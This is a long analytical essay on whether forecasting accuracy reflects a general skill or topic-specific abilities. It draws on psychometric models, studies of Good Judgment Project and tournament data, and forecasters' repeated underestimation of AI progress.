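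Such elements are easy to find in forecasting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how the Good Judgment Project trained people to compare a question with several sets of past cases, to average polls or expert panels when they had more than one, and to extrapolate trends in quantities that change continuously. Each technique is useful for some topics and not for others, and people can learn one without the rest. For example, averaging polls helps with elections and referendums but hardly with coups, and extrapolating helps with refugee numbers but not with whether a president will resign.

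In Thomson's model, the total of all a person's elements still correlates with each test (at about 0.77 when tests use 60% of the elements), so there is a general factor in the statistical sense. But the total is only a summary, and it changes only when one of the elements does. Teaching someone a single element improves their scores only on the tests that use it, whereas improving Spearman's general intelligence should improve their scores on every test. The two theories therefore predict different effects of training even when they predict the same correlations.

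In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. In a simplified version with two abilities, a person's final level in each is the level they would have reached without the other, plus 0.3 times their final level in the other. If the levels without this help are uncorrelated and equally variable, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. In forecasting, someone who reads widely knows more past cases, and someone who habitually looks for past cases gets more out of reading. If mutualism is the main reason that topics correlate, the correlations should be low among people new to all the topics and should rise with practice, a rise that Thomson's model does not predict.

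### McFarland's simulations

In the usual version of Thomson's model, a test either uses an element fully or doesn't use it at all, and an element never makes performance worse. McFarland thought this was unrealistic and simulated a looser version. Each simulated person had either one ability or eight unrelated ones, and took ten tests. Each test gave each ability a random weight, which could be large, small or negative, and added random error. The weights varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and McFarland added constants of different sizes to them to change how consistently an ability worked in the same direction across tests. With a constant of 1.8, an ability has a positive weight on about 96% of tests.

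For each setting, McFarland generated 100 tables of correlations, each from 2,000 simulated people. The figures below are averages over those tables.

| Constant added to the weights | One ability: mean correlation (lowest) | Eight abilities: mean correlation (lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 (−0.72) | 0.00 (−0.53) |
| 0.6 | 0.12 (−0.58) | 0.19 (−0.32) |
| 1.2 | 0.27 (−0.23) | 0.43 (0.08) |
| 1.8 | 0.66 (0.17) | 0.72 (0.43) |

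Eight unrelated abilities produced higher correlations than one ability did, and at 1.2 the lowest correlation in a table was positive on average only when there were eight abilities. With several abilities, an unusual weight on one of them matters less. Positive correlations therefore depend on abilities helping consistently, not on how many there are.

McFarland also tried to recover the eight abilities with a common method, which breaks the scores down into weighted sums called principal components and keeps each one that accounts for more variation than a single test. It never kept more than five. At the most consistent setting, it kept one component in 90 of the 100 tables and two in the other ten, so a researcher who saw only the scores would usually have concluded there was one ability. The simulations show that this method can't be relied on to count abilities, but they cannot show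 how many abilities real people have, and the number eight was arbitrary.

### Why the first component always looks general

The method goes wrong because of how principal components work. The first component is the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, for weights whose squares add up to 1. If the scores have equal spread, that variance is

1 + the sum, over all pairs of different topics, of 2 × (first weight) × (second weight) × (their correlation)

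If all the correlations between topics are positive, the weighted sum of topic scores with the most variance gives every topic a positive weight, because changing all negative weights to positive ones of the same size can only increase the variance. The sum therefore looks like a general ability, whatever produced the correlations.

The component's size also follows from the correlations. With n topics and an average correlation of r, it accounts for at least (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variation. For eight topics with an average correlation of 0.3, that is 39%, compared with 12.5% if they were uncorrelated. The large single factor that Mellers and colleagues found in their regional scores is therefore mostly a restatement of the positive correlations and shouldn't count as separate evidence for a general skill.

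Researchers who want to separate general from specific abilities have two standard models. A hierarchical model puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and accumulated knowledge below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. As *Modeling General and Specific Abilities* explains, general ability then affects test scores only through the more specific abilities. A bifactor model treats the two as independent influences on each score. For forecasting it would be:

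score on a question = a × general ability + b × ability on that topic + luck

For example, suppose scores on two questions correlate at 0.06 when the questions share a topic and at 0.03 when they don't. General ability and topic ability then each account for 3% of the variation in scores on a single question, and luck accounts for the other 94%. If people each answer 20 questions on each of five topics, the variation in their total scores breaks down as follows.

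| | General ability | Topic abilities | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one topic (20 questions) | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Overall score (100 questions) | 66% | 13% | 21% |

The overall score mostly reflects general skill because topic-specific abilities, like luck, partly cancel out across topics. But half of the lasting skill on any one topic is specific to that topic. If an organisation hires the overall winner to forecast only epidemics, the first row of the table applies, not the second.

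When psychologists fit bifactor models to real tests, the results are often strange. *Anomalous Results in G-Factor Models* (Eid, Geiser and colleagues, 2017) describes specific factors that vanish and loadings that follow no sensible pattern. In forecasting, the specific factor for elections might vanish, which would make it look as though forecasting elections took only general ability. The "general" factor might instead be skill at forecasting elections, with the other topics' loadings measuring how much they resemble elections.

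Eid and colleagues argue that such anomalies are to be expected, because the models assume that researchers sample both people and topics, with the topics drawn from a larger set of interchangeable ones. Most studies sample only people. Tournament topics are not interchangeable either. IARPA asked about oil prices and changes of leadership because intelligence agencies care about them.

A better fit for a bifactor model than for its rivals also doesn't settle whether the shared factor has one cause or many. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* simulated psychiatric symptoms and found that the usual measures of fit often wrongly favour bifactor models over models with several correlated factors. Van Bork and colleagues (2017), also writing about psychiatric symptoms, add that the true explanation of positive correlations may not be a factor model. Under mutualism,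 for example, abilities influence one another, with no hidden variable behind them.

### Habits that help on every topic

Many causes could make forecasting scores correlate, and some of them involve little judgment about world events. One is reading the news, since someone who reads a newspaper for an extra hour a day learns about elections, wars and epidemics, even though these subjects may be unrelated. Another is how often people update their forecasts, which had the strongest correlation with accuracy in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. A person who checks every open question on Sunday evenings will have more current forecasts on all subjects.

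Caution also helps on every topic. Someone who states 100% on questions they get right 85% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.15. If they said 85% instead, they would average 0.1275 without knowing any more about the subjects. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues studied 241 Good Judgment Project forecasters who had answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. The person with the best Brier score avoided giving 100% to the wrong answer and chose less extreme probabilities when unsure, but had particular trouble with the hardest questions. The person with the highest ability estimate in their item response model made bold forecasts and was often exactly right on hard questions. The model penalizes confident mistakes only lightly, so the two measures partly favor different temperaments, and each temperament could produce its own "general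 factor".

Copying the crowd can create a large correlation between forecasters' scores on different topics. The average of many people's forecasts usually beats most of the individuals, whatever the subject. Suppose half of the entrants in a tournament adopt the crowd's average and so score 0.01 worse than the best possible score on every topic. The other half work alone and score 0.04 worse on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and their skills on different topics are unrelated. Leaving luck aside, scores on any two topics will correlate at 0.53 across all the entrants, entirely because some copy the crowd and others don't.

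A forecaster who copies the crowd because they know it is usually right is showing good judgment and will make better forecasts. But copying doesn't help with a question that nobody else has answered.

One version of the Brier score has a similar effect without any copying. Schuler and colleagues explain that when someone joins a question late, the mean daily Brier score fills in the days they missed with the average score of the people who had already answered.

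### Choosing easy questions and answering late

Tournament entrants can also improve their scores on every topic by choosing which questions to answer and when. Suppose two entrants, Carla and Dev, always know the correct probability and state it. Each topic has easy questions, where one answer is 95% likely, and hard ones, where one answer is 60% likely. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 on an easy question and 0.24 on a hard one. If 80% of Carla's questions on each topic are easy, she averages 0.086. If only 20% of Dev's are, he averages 0.20. Carla's average is less than half of Dev's on every topic, though they are equally good forecasters.

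Standardising scores within each question removes most of Carla's advantage, but it doesn't correct for when people answer. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days. For the first 70 days the right answer is 60%, then news moves it to either 95% or 5%. Dev answers on the first day and updates when the news arrives, so his average over the 100 days is 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 0.18. Carla first answers on day 71 and scores 0.0475, because the ordinary Brier score counts only the days when a person has a forecast in place. She looks much better than Dev even though they answered the same question. If some people usually wait and others usually don't, their scores on different topics will correlate.

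In real tournaments, questions differ enough for this to matter. Merkle and colleagues modeled how much probability people gave to the outcome that occurred. The question alone explained about 15% of the variation, while the forecaster alone explained about 5%. In their model, all but one of the questions became easier as the deadline approached.

The questions people choose to answer may also reveal something about their ability. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters chose to answer more questions than bad ones, and that adding these choices to a model improved its estimates of ability. This finding is about how many questions forecasters answered, not whether they picked easy ones. Good forecasters may answer more because they are diligent, have wide interests, or enjoy doing something they are good at.

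Psychologists disagree about whether forecasting skill includes choosing which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the first two years of the Good Judgment Project using a model that separated ability from these choices. The apparent benefits of teams and training for ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other people in traits associated with strategic answering, so it is hard to tell what caused their better scores.

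In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing answers are "not bugs but features", because accurate forecasters must be able to do both. She proposes a joint tournament with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period, while the organizers experimentally vary training and teamwork.

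Whether Mellers is right to call the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts skills depends partly on the job. An investor benefits from knowing which companies she doesn't understand, because she can ignore them. An intelligence analyst whose minister wants an answer this afternoon can't pick an easier question or wait for more news. Even if choice and timing are skills, they are different from turning a given body of evidence into a probability. If they cause accuracy to correlate across topics, that correlation is not evidence of a general skill at weighing evidence.

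They probably don't explain everything. The 241 people in Merkle and colleagues' analysis answered nearly all the questions, so they had little room to choose among them. Even so, their standardised Brier scores on ten randomly chosen forecasts correlated at 0.59 with their scores on 66 others. The item response model's ability estimates, which take timing into account, correlated at 0.73, although a lasting tendency to make bold forecasts would also make those estimates consistent.

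Forecasting late doesn't explain the superforecasters' advantage either. Schuler and colleagues compared ordinary Brier scores with a time-weighted score that counts errors more heavily as the deadline approaches and treats each day without a forecast as if the person had given every possible answer equal probability. The superforecasters' lead was about 50% larger on the time-weighted score. If they had been doing well mainly by waiting, it should have shrunk. But the time-weighted score reflects promptness as well as judgment, and answering every question promptly is another habit that would raise a person's scores on all topics together. In the paper's simulations, time-weighting measured true foresight better than ordinary scoring when able forecasters also tended to answer earlier, but not when ability and timing were unrelated.

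### When the cause matters

A score that predicts future accuracy is often useful even if no one knows what lies behind it. General intelligence predicts job performance, education and health, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes, and employers could use it for a century while psychologists argued about what it was. Atanasov and Himmelstein list similar uses for measures of forecasting skill, such as giving better forecasters more weight in an average or putting them together in small groups. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Someone who has to pick 50 forecasters out of 5,000 for a tournament similar to the previous one can use that test without knowing whether it measures one ability or many.

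This reply works as long as the new questions and forecasters are like the old ones. The same causes will then contribute in about the same proportions, and the composite score will still predict well.

An advantage on familiar questions may not carry over to new kinds of question. Carla would lose her lead if an agency assigned her questions and wanted immediate answers, and someone who copies the crowd would lose their advantage on a question with no crowd. Advantages based on real knowledge can also shrink. In Thomson's model with 100 elements, suppose a new topic requires 60 elements, but 30 of them are outside the original pool. It will share only 18 elements on average with any old topic, and the correlation will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. We couldn't predict this drop from the high correlations among the old topics. The general-skill view gives more reason to expect an advantage to carry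 over, because skill at weighing evidence should be of some use wherever there is evidence.

Causes that go together in one population may not go together in another, which is a problem when testing new kinds of forecaster. Among the project's volunteers, people who knew a lot about politics also tended to reason well and update often, so a test of political knowledge could partly stand in for tests of reasoning and updating. Among diplomats, who all know a lot about politics, the same test might be a poor measure of reasoning. Language models are a more extreme case, because a model may have read more political news than any person and still be poor at deciding how much one new report should change a probability. A knowledge test that works for people because knowledge and judgment go together in them may therefore not work for models.

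### Have researchers tested this on forecasting data?

Researchers have tested this view only in part. The simulations and the work on bifactor models show what positive correlations can and cannot prove, but they concern mental tests and psychiatric symptoms. No one appears to have published a bifactor analysis of forecasting scores by topic, or directly compared a model with a single general ability to one with several correlated topic abilities. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle and colleagues assumed one ability and left others, such as subject knowledge or skill at long-range forecasts, to future work. They warned that models with more abilities are harder to fit. Setti and colleagues also assumed a single ability for each person.

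The 2017 paper on question choice examined whether a single dimension could describe both how people forecast and which questions they choose. Hauenstein and colleagues went further by separating ability from strategic habits. Neither division is between topics. The evidence that choice and timing affect scores therefore comes from forecasting itself, but the claim that many separate abilities cause the correlations between topics still rests mainly on an analogy with intelligence tests.

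A good test would have the same people answer the same questions on several topics at the same time, without seeing one another's forecasts. This would rule out question choice, timing and copying as explanations. The Forecasting Proficiency Test comes close, since it gives people set questions on several subjects in scheduled waves. But because Thomson's model and Spearman's can produce identical correlations, researchers couldn't tell them apart even with perfect data of this kind. They could learn more from an experiment that teaches one randomly chosen group a narrow skill, such as averaging polls, and another group a general method for updating on evidence, then measures which topics each group improves on.

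## The view that forecasting skill belongs to particular subjects

The third view holds that most forecasting skill is specific to a subject, so a track record is good evidence of skill only on questions close to the ones that produced it. For example, a specialist in nuclear proliferation knows which governments have tried to build a bomb, how long it takes to enrich uranium and what usually happens before a nuclear test, but little of that helps with forecasting next month's inflation figure.

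If forecasting skill belongs to particular subjects, experts should beat skilled generalists on the experts' own subjects, and the ranking of forecasters should change from one subject to the next. Researchers have mostly compared experts with generalists, which is a rough test because the groups differ in more than what they know. Superforecasters, unlike professors, are selected for their forecasting accuracy.

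### Do generalists beat experts?

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, Leech and Yagudin (2022) examined every such comparison they could find and rejected the popular claim that superforecasters using only public news beat American intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 30%. The figure comes from Goldstein and colleagues, who compared a prediction market for analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. That method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. When the volunteers traded in a prediction market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably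 worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 30% advantage therefore came from how the forecasts were combined rather than from the people making them.

The analysts may not have been experts on those questions either. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for intelligence agencies, points out that the tournament covered a wide range of subjects, while analysts tend to specialise. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

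Leech and Yagudin found few other studies. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers were 99% confident that practised forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they would not make the same claim about experts. They were 40% confident that expertise matters more in complex fields such as machine learning.

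A better comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* after 38 of the nearer questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among participants, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public finished 1.82 standard deviations behind the median participant.

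The superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, which is evidence against explaining accuracy entirely by subject knowledge or entirely by a general skill at weighing evidence. Perhaps each group had an advantage that the other lacked. It may also be that no advantage could have helped much on these questions, since individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

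The groups performed similarly overall, but they also had opposite results on two subjects. The first four rows below give the average probability each group assigned to the actual results of AI tests, and the last two give median forecasts for 2024.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
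| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air per year | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |

The experts were closer on all four AI questions, as the subject view predicts, but the superforecasters were closer on both climate questions. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which would explain both results, since this helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. People who know a field may also be enthusiastic about it, and whether that enthusiasm improves their forecasts depends on the field.

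During the pandemic, the Forecasting Collaborative invited social scientists to forecast twelve monthly American data series, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next twelve months, and in November 120 teams forecast the remaining six. In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts, using the same historical data as the teams.

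On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four of the twelve series, but the evidence was substantial only for life satisfaction. The organisers also compared the scientists with three statistical rules that anyone could apply: the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line. The scientists beat all three on one series in the first round and on five in the second.

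Among the scientists, teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, and so were teams with a member who had entered forecasting competitions before. The two advantages were similar in size and very small, each explaining 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. A team's confidence in its forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

A strong version of the subject view requires forecasters to do much better in their own subjects than in others, and none of these studies shows that. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts didn't either, since specialists struggled to beat colleagues who were forecasting outside their own fields.

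### Forecasts that take 25 years to check

Expertise may help on some subjects and not on others. The clearest example comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not finish scoring until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of questions. In both years, participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, participants also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

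The samples were tiny. In 1988, 4 of the 13 participants counted as proliferation experts. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 counted as proliferation experts and 9 as border experts. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale over all three time ranges. The last column shows roughly what someone would have scored by using the overall frequency of change as the forecast for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

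| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The experts were much better on proliferation, mainly at telling which countries would change status. They had no advantage on borders, though both groups were more accurate than a forecast using only the overall frequency of change. As forecasts reached further ahead, the average error grew about 2.5 times as fast per year on borders as on proliferation. Perhaps a weapons programme takes years of preparation that a specialist can recognise, whereas many borders move because of a war or a political collapse that specialists foresee no better than anyone else.

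The proliferation result depends on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The researchers counted each country separately for each time range and each year they asked, so Pakistan's 1998 tests supplied five of the ten positive outcomes. The significance tests treated these cases as independent and therefore overstate the certainty of the result. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

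Even so, the result is better than Tetlock once expected. In 2015, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that experts in the long-range study had a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years and calls this not terrible. The score is low mostly because changes were rare. Always forecasting no change would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year proliferation questions and 0.23 on the border questions, so 0.07 is a real improvement, but a smaller one than it seems when compared with the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

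Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that good short-range forecasters might do badly at long range because they learn from short tournaments that things change more slowly than they expect. This lesson helps them forecast the next six months but may mislead them about the next twenty years, and they may not know they have learned it.

A forecaster who always gives rare events a 0% chance can outscore a more careful one for decades. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. In each quiet year, the first adds 0.0004 to their total Brier score, where lower is better, and the second adds nothing. If the catastrophe first happens in the fiftieth year, the first forecaster trails for 49 years and then takes the lead, with a total of 0.98 against 1. Anyone who chose between them by score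 during the quiet years would have picked the worse forecaster.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks to humanity by 2100. Participants did disagree about these risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

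Nobody yet knows which long-run estimates are right, so the near-zero correlations don't prove that skill fails to carry over. The more accurate short-range forecasters could also be closer to the truth in their long-run estimates, while the others scatter evenly on both sides of it. But the correlations mean that short-range records did not help decide between the optimists and the pessimists.

### Forecasts of AI progress

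Good forecasters have misjudged AI progress more often than any other subject they regularly forecast. Metaculus had run an AI tournament before the 2022 tournament. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, its forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and were less accurate on AI questions than on the site's average question.

The Olympiad result was worse. If it is treated as a yes-or-no question, the 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95 because the event happened, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

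By late 2026, the best AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but both had trouble forecasting AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of that year, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail.

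In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table shows some of his results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
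| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Problem | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026, by Todd's account (the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow) |

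Todd's own forecasts on the first two rows were higher than those of most experts and superforecasters. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

A few independent specialists also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described an unusually rapid take-off. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they raised the estimate to about 75% by July. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year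 in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. The forecasting errors were mostly about what AI systems can do and how much money they make.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when it can take about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

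These corrections partly support the subject view. A person could have forecast elections very well for a decade without learning how benchmark scores grow. But Todd learned this in months, so the missing knowledge is not much of a barrier between subjects. A good generalist might learn it about as fast.

### How many mistakes was it?

A defender of general skill can reply that the many misses all reflect one surprise, which is that AI improved faster than expected, so every forecast that depended on the speed of its progress went wrong. Even good forecasters should expect to be badly wrong occasionally, and Alexander reports that some experts deny there is any anomaly to explain.

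The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament show how much it matters whether questions are correlated. The superforecasters gave the outcomes 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been the product of these numbers, about 1 in 32,000, and seeing all four happen would be good reason to conclude that the forecasts were bad. If the same burst of progress would settle all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, and even a good forecaster who covers enough subjects will eventually have a surprise that large. For the experts, the same calculation gives 1 in 500 if the questions were independent and at most about 1 in 12 if they were correlated. The true chance lies between these extremes, probably much nearer the correlated one, because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at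 exams and reading too.

This defence works less well for misses in different years. Forecasts were too low in four successive rounds: the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament, the forecasts that Todd scored, and the 5% for a Millennium Problem. By 2025, forecasters could see that earlier forecasts had been too low, and they could see it again in 2026. If each round had been equally likely to come out too high or too low, all four would be too low 1 time in 16, which is not overwhelming evidence of a bias. But superforecasters are supposed to excel at revising their views when the evidence goes against them, and here they kept making the same mistake. Either their general habit of updating was weaker on this subject, or it was outweighed by another general habit, expecting things to change slowly.

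### Shared error and lost ranking

Suppose Eva has an average Brier score of 0.10 on elections and Finn has 0.20. On AI progress, Eva scores 0.60 and Finn scores 0.70. Both did badly, but Eva is still ahead by the same margin, so someone who used their election scores to pick the better forecaster on AI progress would have chosen correctly. If Eva had scored 0.70 and Finn 0.60, their average would have been just as bad, but that person would have chosen wrongly.

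Evidence for subject-specific skill has to show that forecasters rank differently on different subjects. They can all do badly on a new subject without changing their ranking. An error that everyone shares drops out of standardised scores and can't lower the correlation between topics. It therefore has no bearing on whether the skill is general, though it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to act on a forecast of 5%.

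Some evidence from groups suggests that forecasting skill depends on the subject. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitics, but in Todd's comparison their forecasts of AI progress were about as far off as the public's and worse than those of AI experts. An error common to all the groups would not by itself explain why superforecasters lost their lead.

However, rankings are hard to interpret when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, because whoever leans furthest the other way ranks highest. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, so they will look like excellent forecasters when progress is rapid. Separating skill from a lucky bias requires questions with surprises in both directions. The 2022 tournament had a few, with AI progressing faster than expected and climate technology more slowly. Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters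 were about equally accurate.

Group averages are also weak evidence about individuals. Even if superforecasters as a group lost their lead on AI questions, the best geopolitical forecasters among them might still have been the best on AI. Correlating each person's earlier record with their accuracy on AI questions would test this, but neither Todd nor the institute's summary makes that comparison.

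The social scientists' tournaments give a rough idea of how well a ranking of teams survives a shock that everyone misses. The pandemic made the first round's forecasts much worse than the second's. Even so, on 11 of the 12 series, teams that were more accurate in the first round tended to be more accurate in the second. The relation was modest, with a median standardised coefficient of 0.26, and only one of the first round's top teams was among the winners of the second. The Forecasting Collaborative also reports far higher consistency between odd and even months, with correlations of 0.88 in the first round and 0.72 in the second. Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because a team that forecasts too low for June has usually forecast too low for July as well. These comparisons show that a ranking can survive a shared error, but they are all within a subject, so they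 don't show that a ranking carries over to other subjects.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) examines how well people who were right about AI have forecast everything else. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps and AI persuasion that changed people's political views, none of which happened to the extent he predicted. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, has a similar pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but China has not merged its AI laboratories into one national effort, which he and his co-authors expected by mid-2026.

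Nardo's explanation is that the method that worked for forecasting AI capabilities doesn't transfer to politics. People who took AI's steady growth curves seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, forecast capabilities very well. There is no such curve for how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate.

The examples come mostly from one person, Kokotajlo, and Nardo doesn't compare his political forecasts with anyone else's. Nardo also says that politics is much harder to predict, so other forecasters might have done just as badly, which would again be a shared error. Kokotajlo's forecasts are famous because they were right about AI, and anyone picked for an outstanding record on one subject should be less outstanding on the next. If skill at forecasting technology and skill at forecasting politics correlate at 0.5, someone three standard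 deviations above average on technology can expect to be about one and a half above average on politics. That person would get a lot of politics wrong despite being better at it than about 93% of forecasters.

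## Is anything left after intelligence, knowledge and effort?

The three views differ on whether the general factor in forecasting is more than intelligence, knowledge and effort, whether language models share it, and whether it extends to questions whose answers nobody can check. Research on human forecasters can at least show how much of the factor is explained by intelligence, knowledge and effort.

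If there is a general skill at weighing evidence, people who are equally intelligent, informed and hard-working should still differ in forecasting accuracy. If the factor is a combination of ordinary advantages, the unexplained differences should shrink as researchers measure more of those advantages and measure them better. If forecasting skill is specific to particular subjects, tests with no subject matter should predict accuracy poorly.

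### Test scores against track records

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared traits with track records as predictors of accuracy over two seasons of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In 2018, 326 volunteers spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, then forecast on questions such as who would win Mexico's presidential election and the price of gold on September 5. In 2019, 547 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk took a shorter set of tests and were paid for weekly sessions of at least five forecasts.

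Traits, including education, age and gender, explained 14% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Education contributed most among the volunteers. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, few of whom had degrees, education contributed nothing, and intelligence accounted for more than half of the explained variation.

The researchers then added each person's record as questions resolved, and predicted accuracy on later questions. The record became more useful than the traits after 20 questions. The explained share reached 57% with 80 resolved questions in the first season and 53% with 200 in the second. Those figures use ability estimates from an item response model, and simple averages of past accuracy gave 34% and 41%.

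In a stricter test, the researchers fitted their models to one set of questions and checked the predictions on another. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Prediction based on | 2018 season | 2019 season |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Someone who already knows a forecaster's record therefore gains nothing from their test scores. The record reflects whatever the traits contribute, plus something the tests missed.

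The tests may have missed it because some of them were poor. The political knowledge quiz had an internal consistency of 0.44 in the first season and zero in the second, when a person's answer to one question gave no indication of how they would answer the others. The quiz's weak correlation with accuracy (about 0.1) is therefore little evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

Poor measurement is a less convincing explanation for the modest correlations between reasoning tests and accuracy. In the second season, a number series test, in which people work out the missing number in a pattern, had an internal consistency of 0.77 and correlated with accuracy at 0.30. Accuracy on the two halves of that season correlated at 0.54, which implies a reliability of about 0.70 for the whole season. Correcting for measurement error in both raises the correlation to 0.30 / √(0.77 × 0.70), or 0.41, so skill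 at number series would account for about 17% of the lasting differences in accuracy. A broader measure of intelligence might account for more, but 17% leaves a lot to explain.

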